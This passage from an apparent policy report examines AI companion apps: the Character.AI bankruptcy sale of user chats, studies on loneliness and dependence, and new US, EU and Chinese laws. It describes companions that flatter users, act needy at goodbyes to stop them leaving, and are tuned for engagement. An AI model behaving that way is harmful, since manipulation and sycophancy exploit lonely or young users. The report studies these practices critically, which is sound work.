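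The states objected that the buyer could use the records as it liked, sell them again and ignore requests to delete them. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, described the plan as an auction of people's "most private moments" (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The states wanted the court to keep children's conversations and other sensitive information out of any sale, and to hold the buyer to Character.AI's original privacy commitments. They also argued that nobody could transfer the app without the safeguards state law requires.

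The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, it explained that users' information was moving with the app so that they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a reasonable answer for people who still use the app, because a companion that lost its history would be a poor substitute for the old one. It is much weaker for people who have left. If 12 million of the 163 million users are active in a month, more than nine in ten are not, and most of them don't need a new owner to hold their old conversations. (Some of the 163 million may already have deleted their accounts.)

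The company also announced that it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or associated data to Smirks and Pangs. That meets one of the states' main demands, at least in part, but a child who registered with a false adult age would still appear as an adult in the records. The states had also objected to selling chats that people wrote as minors, and it isn't clear from the announcement whether the company would withhold chats that an 18-year-old wrote at 15. The company did not promise to delete the records it withheld.

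### Do the old promises bind the buyer?

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.ai and its users' data. Their notice to the court raised child safety, age checks, privacy and chatbots that pose as doctors. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company's template for the sale contract contained none of the nine conditions.

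Smirks and Pangs signed a fuller contract on November 16. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract's terms, and the table compares them with what the company has told users and the public.

| Promise or term | Where it appears | Effect on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" | Character.AI's privacy policy | The contract doesn't require the buyer to follow the policy |
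| Statements about users' consent, age checks and minors | Contract, made by the seller | They expire when the sale closes |
| Chats move "without requiring any further consent" | Contract, as something the court must order | The buyer need not ask users |
| No liability for users' earlier interactions with the app | Contract, as something the court must order | Protects the buyer from claims over past chats |
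| The buyer is "committed" to high safety and privacy standards | Company announcement of December 2 | None known under the contract |

The contract also requires a court order that places no duties on the buyer beyond those it has accepted. If Judge Shannon added the states' conditions anyway, Smirks and Pangs could presumably accept them, renegotiate or withdraw. These terms date from before the auction. The company has since changed at least one by excluding minors' accounts, so the final version may differ in other ways.

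Under the November terms, the company's privacy promises would not bind Smirks and Pangs. The new operator would still have to obey the law, but it could drop protections that Character.AI had adopted voluntarily, such as its limits on minors. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the transfer itself illegal because the company promised not to sell users' data. A user who read only that promise would have had good reason to feel safe, but the company's policy also allowed it to pass on personal information if its ownership changed.

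### A sale or a shutdown?

A sale to Smirks and Pangs would keep millions of companions running, but it would also give intimate records to an owner that has to earn back what it paid. The app's running losses would add even more pressure to make money. At the rate the company was losing money in August, Smirks and Pangs would lose as much as its cash payment in about three months. It won't inherit the old debts and may employ fewer people, but computing alone seems to have cost more than the app earned.

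The new owner will therefore have to change something. It could raise prices, show more ads, run cheaper models or find new uses for the chats. A cheaper model might change companions' personalities, the kind of loss Replika's users mourned. Octave's investors might also fund losses for a while, as Character.AI's earlier investors did. The company has announced only that Smirks and Pangs will continue to operate the app.

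A shutdown would end every relationship on Character.AI, but it would not by itself delete users' records. A bankrupt company has to raise what it can for its creditors, so it has a reason to sell its data even after the app has closed. The records could also be lost by accident. Character.AI wanted to pay cloud and safety vendors up to $2.5 million because losing those vendors could wipe out its data.

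The court could partly avoid this choice by treating active and former users differently. Active users' chats could move to the buyer unless they refused within a set period, while former users' chats would move only with their consent. The company would delete the rest. This would preserve existing relationships and keep most of the 163 million users' records away from the buyer.

Such privacy limits would probably lower the sale price, leaving less for creditors. But the winning cash bid was more than twice the opening one, even though the final terms excluded minors' accounts. This doesn't prove that privacy limits cost creditors little, because minors could no longer chat openly and their accounts were worth less to a buyer. Former users' chats may be worth more, because a companion that remembers them gives them a reason to come back.

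## Do competition and user choice correct the incentive?

Character.AI's bankruptcy gives some support to the view that markets punish weak protections, since lawsuits over harm to children helped drive investors away. People who hold this view also argue that adults know best what comforts them. They expect an operator whose companions harass or manipulate people to get bad reviews and lose subscribers, while a careful operator can advertise its care and charge for it. On this view, competition would correct the incentive to weaken protections, and legal limits would mostly take comfort away from people who have little else.

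Eugenia Kuyda, now an adviser to Replika, defends companion apps in MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026). She says she talks openly about the risks, but "we’re not in an epidemic of loneliness because of companion apps". *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 827 companion users, who also widely acknowledged the risk of becoming dependent.

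### Do companions relieve loneliness?

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the best experiments on the benefits of these apps. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes on a single activity and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
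| Chatting with an AI they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, while the drop after watching YouTube was small enough to be chance. In a longer experiment, people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Loneliness fell by about 6 points per session, and after their chats people were about 5 points less lonely than a group that only answered the questions. The drops were similar in size on every day after the first, so most of the relief had probably worn off by the next chat.

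The researchers also gave GPT-4 three sets of instructions. It reduced loneliness by 8.7 points as a caring companion and by 2.1 points as a formal assistant, but had no effect as a tool for grammar and arithmetic. Most of the difference came from whether people felt heard. A protection that makes a companion formal or evasive could therefore deprive users of this benefit.

The researchers built the companion in these experiments themselves and had no subscription to sell, so the results show what the technology can do when nobody is trying to profit from it. People in the first experiment got more relief from the companion than they expected, which is encouraging about companions but counts against the claim that adults can judge them in advance.

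Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) report a more dramatic benefit in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. In late 2021 they surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for over a month, and 63% described at least one positive outcome. Thirty wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Among the few who were unhappy with the app, one felt dependent on it, two disliked its sexual conversations, and five thought the paid upgrades put support out of reach.

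The survey had no comparison group and left out anyone who had stopped using Replika within a month, so it can't show how many of the thirty users would have found help elsewhere, or how many others got worse. Replika at that time also referred anyone who used words associated with suicide to a crisis line, and this protection may account for some of the benefit.

Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz published a critique in the same journal in November 2025. In SOCKS's *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*, a notice on a University of Vermont website, Zimmerman accuses the researchers of taking "Replika’s narrative at face value" and leaving out how Luka marketed the app. Maples and her colleagues replied that later marketing couldn't show who had used Replika in 2021, and that they had contacted the company only for information their ethics board needed. Their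 reply is fair on the marketing but doesn't solve the problem of who the survey left out.

### Does the relief last?

Longer trials have been less encouraging. In a study described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam improved mood more than journaling did, but did no more for loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the paired students had met briefly beforehand, which gave the human partner an advantage. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of companion chat with word games and also found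 no significant effect on loneliness.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and sought a relationship. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

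At the end of the study, people with the warmer versions had no better emotional or social health than people with the colder ones. But on a 100-point scale, they scored about 6 points higher both for sadness when conversations ended and for wanting to seek AI companionship in future. People found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence, though it is far from a diagnosis of addiction. Giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one led to about one more person showing this pattern.

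*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run by OpenAI and MIT, which people often cite as proof that heavy chatbot use makes users lonely. The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Participants had to use it for at least five minutes a day.

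The clearest randomised result is that people spent more time with the engaging voice than with text, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4. For the same amount of use, people in both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could choose freely, but less dependent. The loneliness and dependence comparisons are weaker evidence because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the assigned voice had affected.

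The finding about heavy use is only a correlation. People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra chatting. Average loneliness decreased during the trial, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the decrease could have been seasonal.

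Two studies from 2026, each lasting a year, also rely on correlations. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* repeatedly surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. Increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. It did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected on that measure went on to use chatbots more.

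*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged reported lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this link. The links were weak, and the researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to the app because they were already seeing less of their friends. Users with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions have the strongest reason to buy one, but work from the same laboratory, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), found lower well-being among them.

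### How more use can mean less benefit

The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* discusses Folk and Dunn's results. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) had already used potato chips to explain why people overuse online platforms. In its example, a guest empties a bowl of chips and the host refills it, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

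Their model splits a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a reflective self, which decides whether to open the app at all. Applied to a companion app, the model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a message to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each message, that the reflective self wants another.
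- *p* is the chance that a message hooks the impulsive self, so that the user reads the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The reflective self wants an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) messages and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the user stays for another *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) messages on impulse and loses *W* on each. The expected number of messages *T* and the expected net benefit *S* are therefore:

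*T* = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

If *S* would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. Suppose a message is worth 2 and the alternative is worth 1.

| Version of the app | *q* | *p* | Messages per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
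| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The operator in this model wants to make users happy but can see only what they do. An A/B test that counted messages would score the very moreish version, which gives users a benefit of 1, almost as highly as the more interesting version, which gives them 20. If the operator keeps making its companion harder to leave, use will climb steadily until the user suddenly quits.

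Competition helps somewhat, because a good rival raises *W*, the value of doing something else. If *W* rises from 1 to 1.5, the operator can stretch a visit to only about 13 messages before the user gives up, instead of 20. Subscriptions may help too, since people are more likely to reflect when a renewal comes due than in the middle of a conversation.

But the model assumes that users can accurately estimate what they get from an app overall and can freely take up the alternative. It also counts only the wishes users have on reflection, which is debatable. For example, someone who had planned to sleep but keeps talking to the app through a bad night may have been right to stay.

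### Can users tell how an operator has tuned a companion?

Users notice crude attempts to keep them engaged. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the most relationship-seeking version put people off. They most liked a version at half that strength, which also produced the most attachment and the greatest desire for more AI companionship. A company that followed its customers' ratings would therefore end up near the strength that produces the most attachment. Similarly, in the Harvard farewell experiments, needy goodbyes made people want to quit the app, while a teasing hint did not.

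People also mistook a friendly manner for memory. Participants whose AI had no access to earlier chats still rated the warmer versions 13 points higher for personalisation. Users of real apps have even less information to judge by. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* notes that frequent updates to Replika caused companions to lose their personality without explanation, leaving users to guess why.

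Safety is hard to sell because a careless operator can claim as easily as a careful one that its companion is good for people, and customers can't easily check either claim. For example, one of Replika's sign-up screens credits Stanford University with finding "stimulation of other human relationships, not displacement", according to The Luddite's *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026), a post on a blog run by critics of the Maples et al. survey. In the survey itself, 8% of the participants outside the group of thirty reported displacement, 23% stimulation and 69% neither. The blog is openly hostile to the researchers, but its complaint about this screen is justified.

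Independent tests could make honest claims more valuable. An auditor can send every app the same farewell messages and publish the results, as the Harvard team did. Customers could then compare how the apps respond, though operators might improve only what the auditor measured.

### Can users take a companion elsewhere?

Switching companion apps is harder than switching music services. A user can rebuild a playlist in an afternoon, but a companion rebuilt from a Character.AI transcript won't answer in quite the same way on a rival's model. Some Soulmate users tried to move their companions to other apps, but only because Soulmate closed.

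Suppose a rival app is worth $5 a month more to a user, and losing the old companion would hurt as much as losing $100. Switching makes up for that loss only after 20 months. Until then, the operator can let its service get worse by up to $5 a month without giving that user a good reason to leave.

Many people do leave, however. Of the 439 people whom Zhang and colleagues reached after a year, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. People who had come mainly for companionship were about as likely to stop as anyone else, which is evidence against the idea that attachment traps most users. Heavy users were more likely to stay. The survey didn't measure whether those who stayed had wanted to leave.

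Attachment also gives an operator room to improve its protections, because a user who won't leave a companion over a price rise may not leave over an age check. New customers aren't yet attached and can pick whichever app offers the most on the first evening. That is also when a warm, clingy companion has its greatest advantage, judging by the 11-point lead in Kirk's trial.

### What happens to an operator that tightens alone?

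No published count seems to show how many subscribers left Replika in 2023 after it restricted erotic roleplay, or how many of them joined another app. With those numbers, the restriction should be a good test of whether users move to rivals with looser rules. Kuyda's early report of a small revenue dip doesn't provide either number, and forum users who asked about refunds may have been giving up companion apps altogether.

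If an operator limits sexual content and, say, a fifth of its subscribers move to an app without limits, it loses their fees and can no longer give them whatever protection it offered. The people who stay may be those who needed the limit least. An operator that expects this will wait for its rivals to add limits first, and they have the same reason to wait. A rule that bound all of them would remove much of the disadvantage of going first, except against apps that could ignore it.

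Luka's restoration of the older companions and OpenAI's return of GPT-4o also complicate the argument for competition. In both cases, customers had suffered a real loss and got a remedy faster than any court would have provided. But they were pushing for looser limits or a more flattering model. Customers can punish a company for changing a companion abruptly and still reward it for weak protections.

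### Where market discipline is likely to work

Competition should be best at correcting faults that adult subscribers can see and dislike, such as crashes, forgetfulness, price rises and crude flattery like GPT-4o's in April 2025. But even visible faults can last, as Replika's unwanted sexual advances did.

Competition and user choice do little to correct tuning that users enjoy or can't detect, since few people will leave an app over something they haven't noticed. A subscriber may be content with each conversation but later regret having spent a year using the app.

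User choice is less likely to protect minors, because a parent who might choose a safer app often doesn't know that the child is using a companion app, and a child may prefer whichever app asks the fewest questions. Julian De Freitas, whose experiments provide the best evidence for the apps' benefits, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that chatbots aimed at young or elderly people would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation.

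An app's crisis response matters only at a moment the user didn't plan for when choosing the app. Someone already in a suicidal crisis isn't comparing apps, and may not want one that interrupts with a hotline number. Serious failures are rare enough that most customers will never see one, so users can learn little about them from reviews and ratings. The pressure on Character.AI over such failures came mainly from bereaved parents and state attorneys general, while millions of customers kept using the app.

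## What does the law now require of operators?

Legislators have focused on minors and users in crisis, the people competition protects least. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that twelve US states had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026. The earliest laws require warnings and crisis referrals. Several that take effect in 2027 also regulate how a companion behaves, mainly towards minors.

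### Crisis referrals and reminders

New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, has applied since November 5, 2025. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), in the legal database AGORA, reproduces the text. To offer a companion, an operator must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. It must also tell every user, including adults, that they are not talking to a human. The operator must give this notice when an interaction begins, though one opening notice a day is enough, and at least every three hours as the interaction continues.

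California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It too requires a crisis protocol for all users, which the operator must publish. The operator must tell adults that the companion is AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always say that the companion is AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the state will publish the figures. These will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more users in distress or better detection.

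Most of these duties cost operators little. Many companion users already know they are talking to software. Character.AI's users average two hours a day, so a typical user would rarely see a reminder that appears every three hours, though the heaviest users would see it.

An earlier draft of SB 243, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the app more. The final law omits this duty, which addressed the commercial incentive directly and would have covered adults. Later amendments also removed independent audits and reminders for adults, and the bill lost some of its supporters as a result, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Legislature.

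### California's Adam's Law

On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law keeps SB 243's broad definition of a companion, so it probably covers some general assistants too.

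Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect most apps to rely on the age signal that California will require phones and app stores to send. A web browser may not send a signal, in which case the operator must check the user's age itself. The state's draft regulations accept an estimate from the user's face, a government ID, or a cryptographic proof of age that reveals nothing else. They do not accept a user's self-reported age, which was all Character.AI asked for until late 2025.

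GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the full text. From July 1, 2027, operators that admit minors must start them on these settings, which only a parent can change:

- no memory carried from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17
- no push notifications
- a limit of one hour per session
- a limit of two hours a day across all the operator's companions

The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop its chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, or flattering the child excessively. The chatbots may not discourage breaks or present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. These last two rules cover practices similar to those researchers found in the apps, where companions act needy when users say goodbye and express pleasure when users buy them things. If a child seems about to attempt suicide,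 the operator must alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess and reduce its risks to children. Independent audits start by 2029, but companies with revenue under $500 million a year are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's revenue was running at about $64 million a year in August 2026, and Chai has reported less. Until 2032, the audits will therefore apply to companies the size of Meta but not to the specialist apps that depend most on users' attachment.

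An operator that excludes minors only has to check users' ages and publish how it does so. This may well be the cheapest way for a small company to comply.

The law also seems to leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements don't apply until July 1. Between those dates, California's companion laws would not require break reminders for minors or measures against sexual content. The crisis protocol would stay in force.

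### New York's ban and Connecticut's SB 5

New York has gone further than California by banning AI companionship for minors almost entirely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on October 28, 2026, and LaCasse quotes her as saying minors would lose access to chatbots "that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not offer minors from January 1, 2027. They include human emotions, any suggestion of a personal relationship, flattery and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. A chatbot also may not use anything personal that a minor told it in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. A chatbot without these features would hardly be a companion. The law also covers general assistants, because it exempts productivity tools only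 if they can't discuss anything else.

Adults will have to pass an age check before they can use any of these features. An operator may not accept a user's own claim to be an adult unless the attorney general's regulations allow it. The operator must offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous. It must delete the information immediately after the check.

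One of the twelve features concerns the commercial incentive directly. It covers replies that "optimize user engagement" in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A breach could be difficult to prove if the operator never built guardrails, because there would be nothing to override. Records of what a reward model learned to predict, like those Chai published, would be useful evidence.

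*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes a supporter, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For instance, a chatbot that tells a child "that was a brilliant question" may be flattering them, and an operator facing a large penalty might remove ordinary encouragement to be safe.

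The New York law also partly addresses the states' concern that Character.AI's buyer could drop the company's voluntary limits on minors. The sale is due to close around December 31, and from January 1 the buyer couldn't lawfully offer minors in New York a companion that claims to have feelings or a relationship with them.

Connecticut's SB 5 falls between the two approaches. It was enacted on May 27, 2026, according to the law firm Hunton, and its companion duties begin on January 1, 2027, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Connecticut Signs PA 26-15* (2026). Operators must detect and respond to expressions of self-harm. If a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human, the operator must either keep a notice on screen or repeat it every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

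Connecticut's rules on minors cover any user the operator knows, or has grounds to suspect, is under 18. They forbid romantic interactions and manipulative techniques intended to extend engagement, such as encouraging a child to withdraw from family or fostering "inappropriate emotional dependence". Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the law doesn't fully define that phrase. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks SB 5 may in practice ban chatbots for minors, because its definition seems to include every general assistant and developers can't reliably prevent a language model from producing particular replies.

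### Are age checks and bans worth the cost?

Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that legislators are copying measures that failed on social media. The report, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects that age checks inconvenience adults and force chatbots to collect more personal information, and that bans cut children off from useful tools. It also opposes mandatory time limits and warns against making flattery a scapegoat.

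ITIF's alternative is a flag that parents could set once on a child's device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content, and adults wouldn't have to prove their age. Ambrose also favours better parental controls and rules on how chatbots handle children's suicidal thoughts.

Supporters of binding duties reply that families can't manage this alone. Newsom said that parents "can't compete with the engineering", Lecher reports. *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026), from Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's office, reports that Senator Steve Padilla, the main author of Adam's Law, cited the consequences of legislators' inaction on social media. According to Padilla's office, Adam Raine's parents said that companies had released companions with "vastly inadequate" protections to children.

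For app users, California's law and ITIF's proposal differ less than they seem to. California's age signal gives the operator only an age bracket, which is little more than ITIF's flag would reveal. The main difference is that California requires an age for every account, whereas parents would have to choose to set ITIF's flag, so a child whose parents never set it would look like an adult to the operator.

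ITIF's privacy objection is stronger where operators have to scan faces or inspect IDs. These checks could link a user's legal name to years of intimate conversations, and the sale of Character.AI's chats shows that such records can end up with a company the user never chose. Deletion rules like New York's reduce this risk if operators follow them.

The objection about access is strongest against New York's law because it covers ordinary assistants, and a feature that seems risky in a companion can be useful in a tutor. Twelve hours after a lesson, for example, a tutor could no longer use what a student had said about why fractions make them anxious. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* opposed an earlier version of the bill, warning that it would cover educational and research tools. California's approach takes less away from minors, who keep access within limits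 that a parent can adjust. Even OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". A company that expects to tighten its protections anyway benefits if its rivals have to do the same.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers companion apps under its general rules but has no rules specific to them. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

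Few of the tactics in the Harvard farewell study would clearly meet that test. A message that hints at a secret may well change a user's decision to leave, but 80 extra seconds of chat is not significant harm. A regulator would need evidence of how such messages affect users over months, which researchers have not yet produced.

Article 5 also bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the system uses no purposefully manipulative technique. It would suit a case about children. Loneliness is not on the list, so a regulator would have to argue that it is part of a person's social situation.

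Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, and Mills reports that the European Commission has published guidelines on it. The duty adds little for a Replika user who designed the companion and knows it is an AI.

The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026 to deal with dark patterns and addictive design. That law could cover the engagement features that the AI Act does not. But it imposes no duties yet, because the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on it first.

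### China

China's rules on human-like interactive AI, which took effect on July 15, 2026, come closest to regulating the relationship between user and companion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. The draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public, whatever the user's age.

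The draft barred operators from designing apps to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or induce dependence. It required operators to watch for signs of dependence and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user threatened suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors needed a guardian's consent for emotional companionship.

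The draft also covered how users leave and how services close, which the American laws do not. It required operators to provide an easy exit and stop promptly when the user asked, so an operator whose companion begged the user to stay would have been in breach. Before withdrawing a feature, operators had to take steps such as telling users in advance. The draft set no minimum notice period, however, and users may get very little time in practice, as when Qwen shut down its companions immediately in July.

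Monitoring for dependence requires the operator to analyse users' emotions continuously. This creates a sensitive record in any country. It is especially worrying where the state can readily demand data from companies, because a rule meant to protect users from the operator may then expose them to the authorities.

### The US federal government

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Luka and Chai Research, which specialize in such chatbots, did not receive orders.

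The FTC asked how the companies make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked how they enforce age limits and what they do with information from conversations. Full answers could show whether managers knew how much a protection would reduce their user numbers or revenue, which is the evidence the lawsuits most lack.

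The FTC issued these orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions, and it published its report in September 2024. The companion inquiry requires operators only to answer the FTC's questions, though the FTC can use what it learns to open an investigation.

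Several bills are before Congress, including the CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026. Ambrose describes it as centred on parental controls. In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, even as President Trump warned states not to regulate it themselves. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that an executive order already encourages federal action against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. Operators therefore can't be sure that every duty under state law will survive, which gives them a reason to delay expensive changes.

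### Penalties and enforcement

| Law | Applies from | Penalty or remedy | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Anyone a violation has injured |
| California, Adam's Law | January 2027; most duties July 2027 | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional | Public prosecutors; harmed children or their parents, for actual damages |
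| New York, minors' law | January 2027 | Up to $25,000 per violation, repayment of profits, destruction of data | Attorney general |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | January 2027 | Remedies under the state's unfair-trade law | Attorney general; private plaintiffs, for the rules on minors |
| EU AI Act | February 2025 (manipulation); August 2026 (disclosure) | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for manipulation; €15 million or 3% for non-disclosure | National authorities |

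These sums could affect whether an operator complies. Under Adam's Law, one negligent violation affecting 1,000 children could cost $5 million, nearly all of Character.AI's revenue for August 2026. New York's power to recover profits may matter more, because it removes the gain from breaking the rule, however large. A court there can also order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, possibly including a reward model.

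Penalties deter an operator less when it is close to failure. A company losing $8 million a month may reasonably care more about next month's subscriptions than about a judgment that is two years away and would fall partly on its creditors.

Users can sue when a prosecutor won't, but only over duties in the statute. An adult in California can sue under SB 243 if a missing crisis protocol injured them, but not because a companion kept talking them out of logging off for a year.

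The best-known government cases so far, such as the states' suits against OpenAI, rely on older laws. Rijo reports that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character.AI's owner in May 2026 over a chatbot that posed as a licensed psychiatrist. Such cases can lead to penalties for deception after the fact, but they don't establish in advance which settings an operator must use for a child's account.

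### What the rules leave out

| Law | Limits engagement-driven design | Age checks | Crisis response | Protection for adults | Notice before change or closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | No | No | Yes | AI notice, crisis referral | No |
| California, SB 243 | No | No | Yes | AI notice if users could be misled, crisis referral | No |
| California, Adam's Law | For minors | Yes, or protect everyone | Yes, for minors | Only if the operator protects everyone | No |
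| New York, minors' law | For minors | Yes | Bans replies that promote self-harm | No | No |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | For minors | Must act on signs that a user is a minor | Yes | AI notice, crisis referral | None reported |
| EU AI Act | Only manipulation likely to cause significant harm | No | No | Yes | No |
| China, 2025 draft | Yes | Must identify minors | Yes, with a human taking over | Yes | Yes, but no fixed period |

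The largest gap in the American laws is protection for adults. The companion statutes in California and New York don't stop an operator from training an adult's chatbot to prolong conversations, charging for a higher level of intimacy or teasing the user at every goodbye. Legislators may have good reasons to let adults choose a flirtatious or devoted companion, but free choice is not a reason to leave them exposed to tuning they can't detect.

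The California and New York laws also don't protect users who lose a companion. Luka could repeat its February 2023 change today without breaching any notice duty in these laws. Adam's Law requires an operator to assess the risks to children before making a substantial modification. Those risks could include grief if it amounted to severe psychological harm, but the operator need not warn anyone. Neither state gives users a right to keep an old version of a companion or to move a companion to another app.

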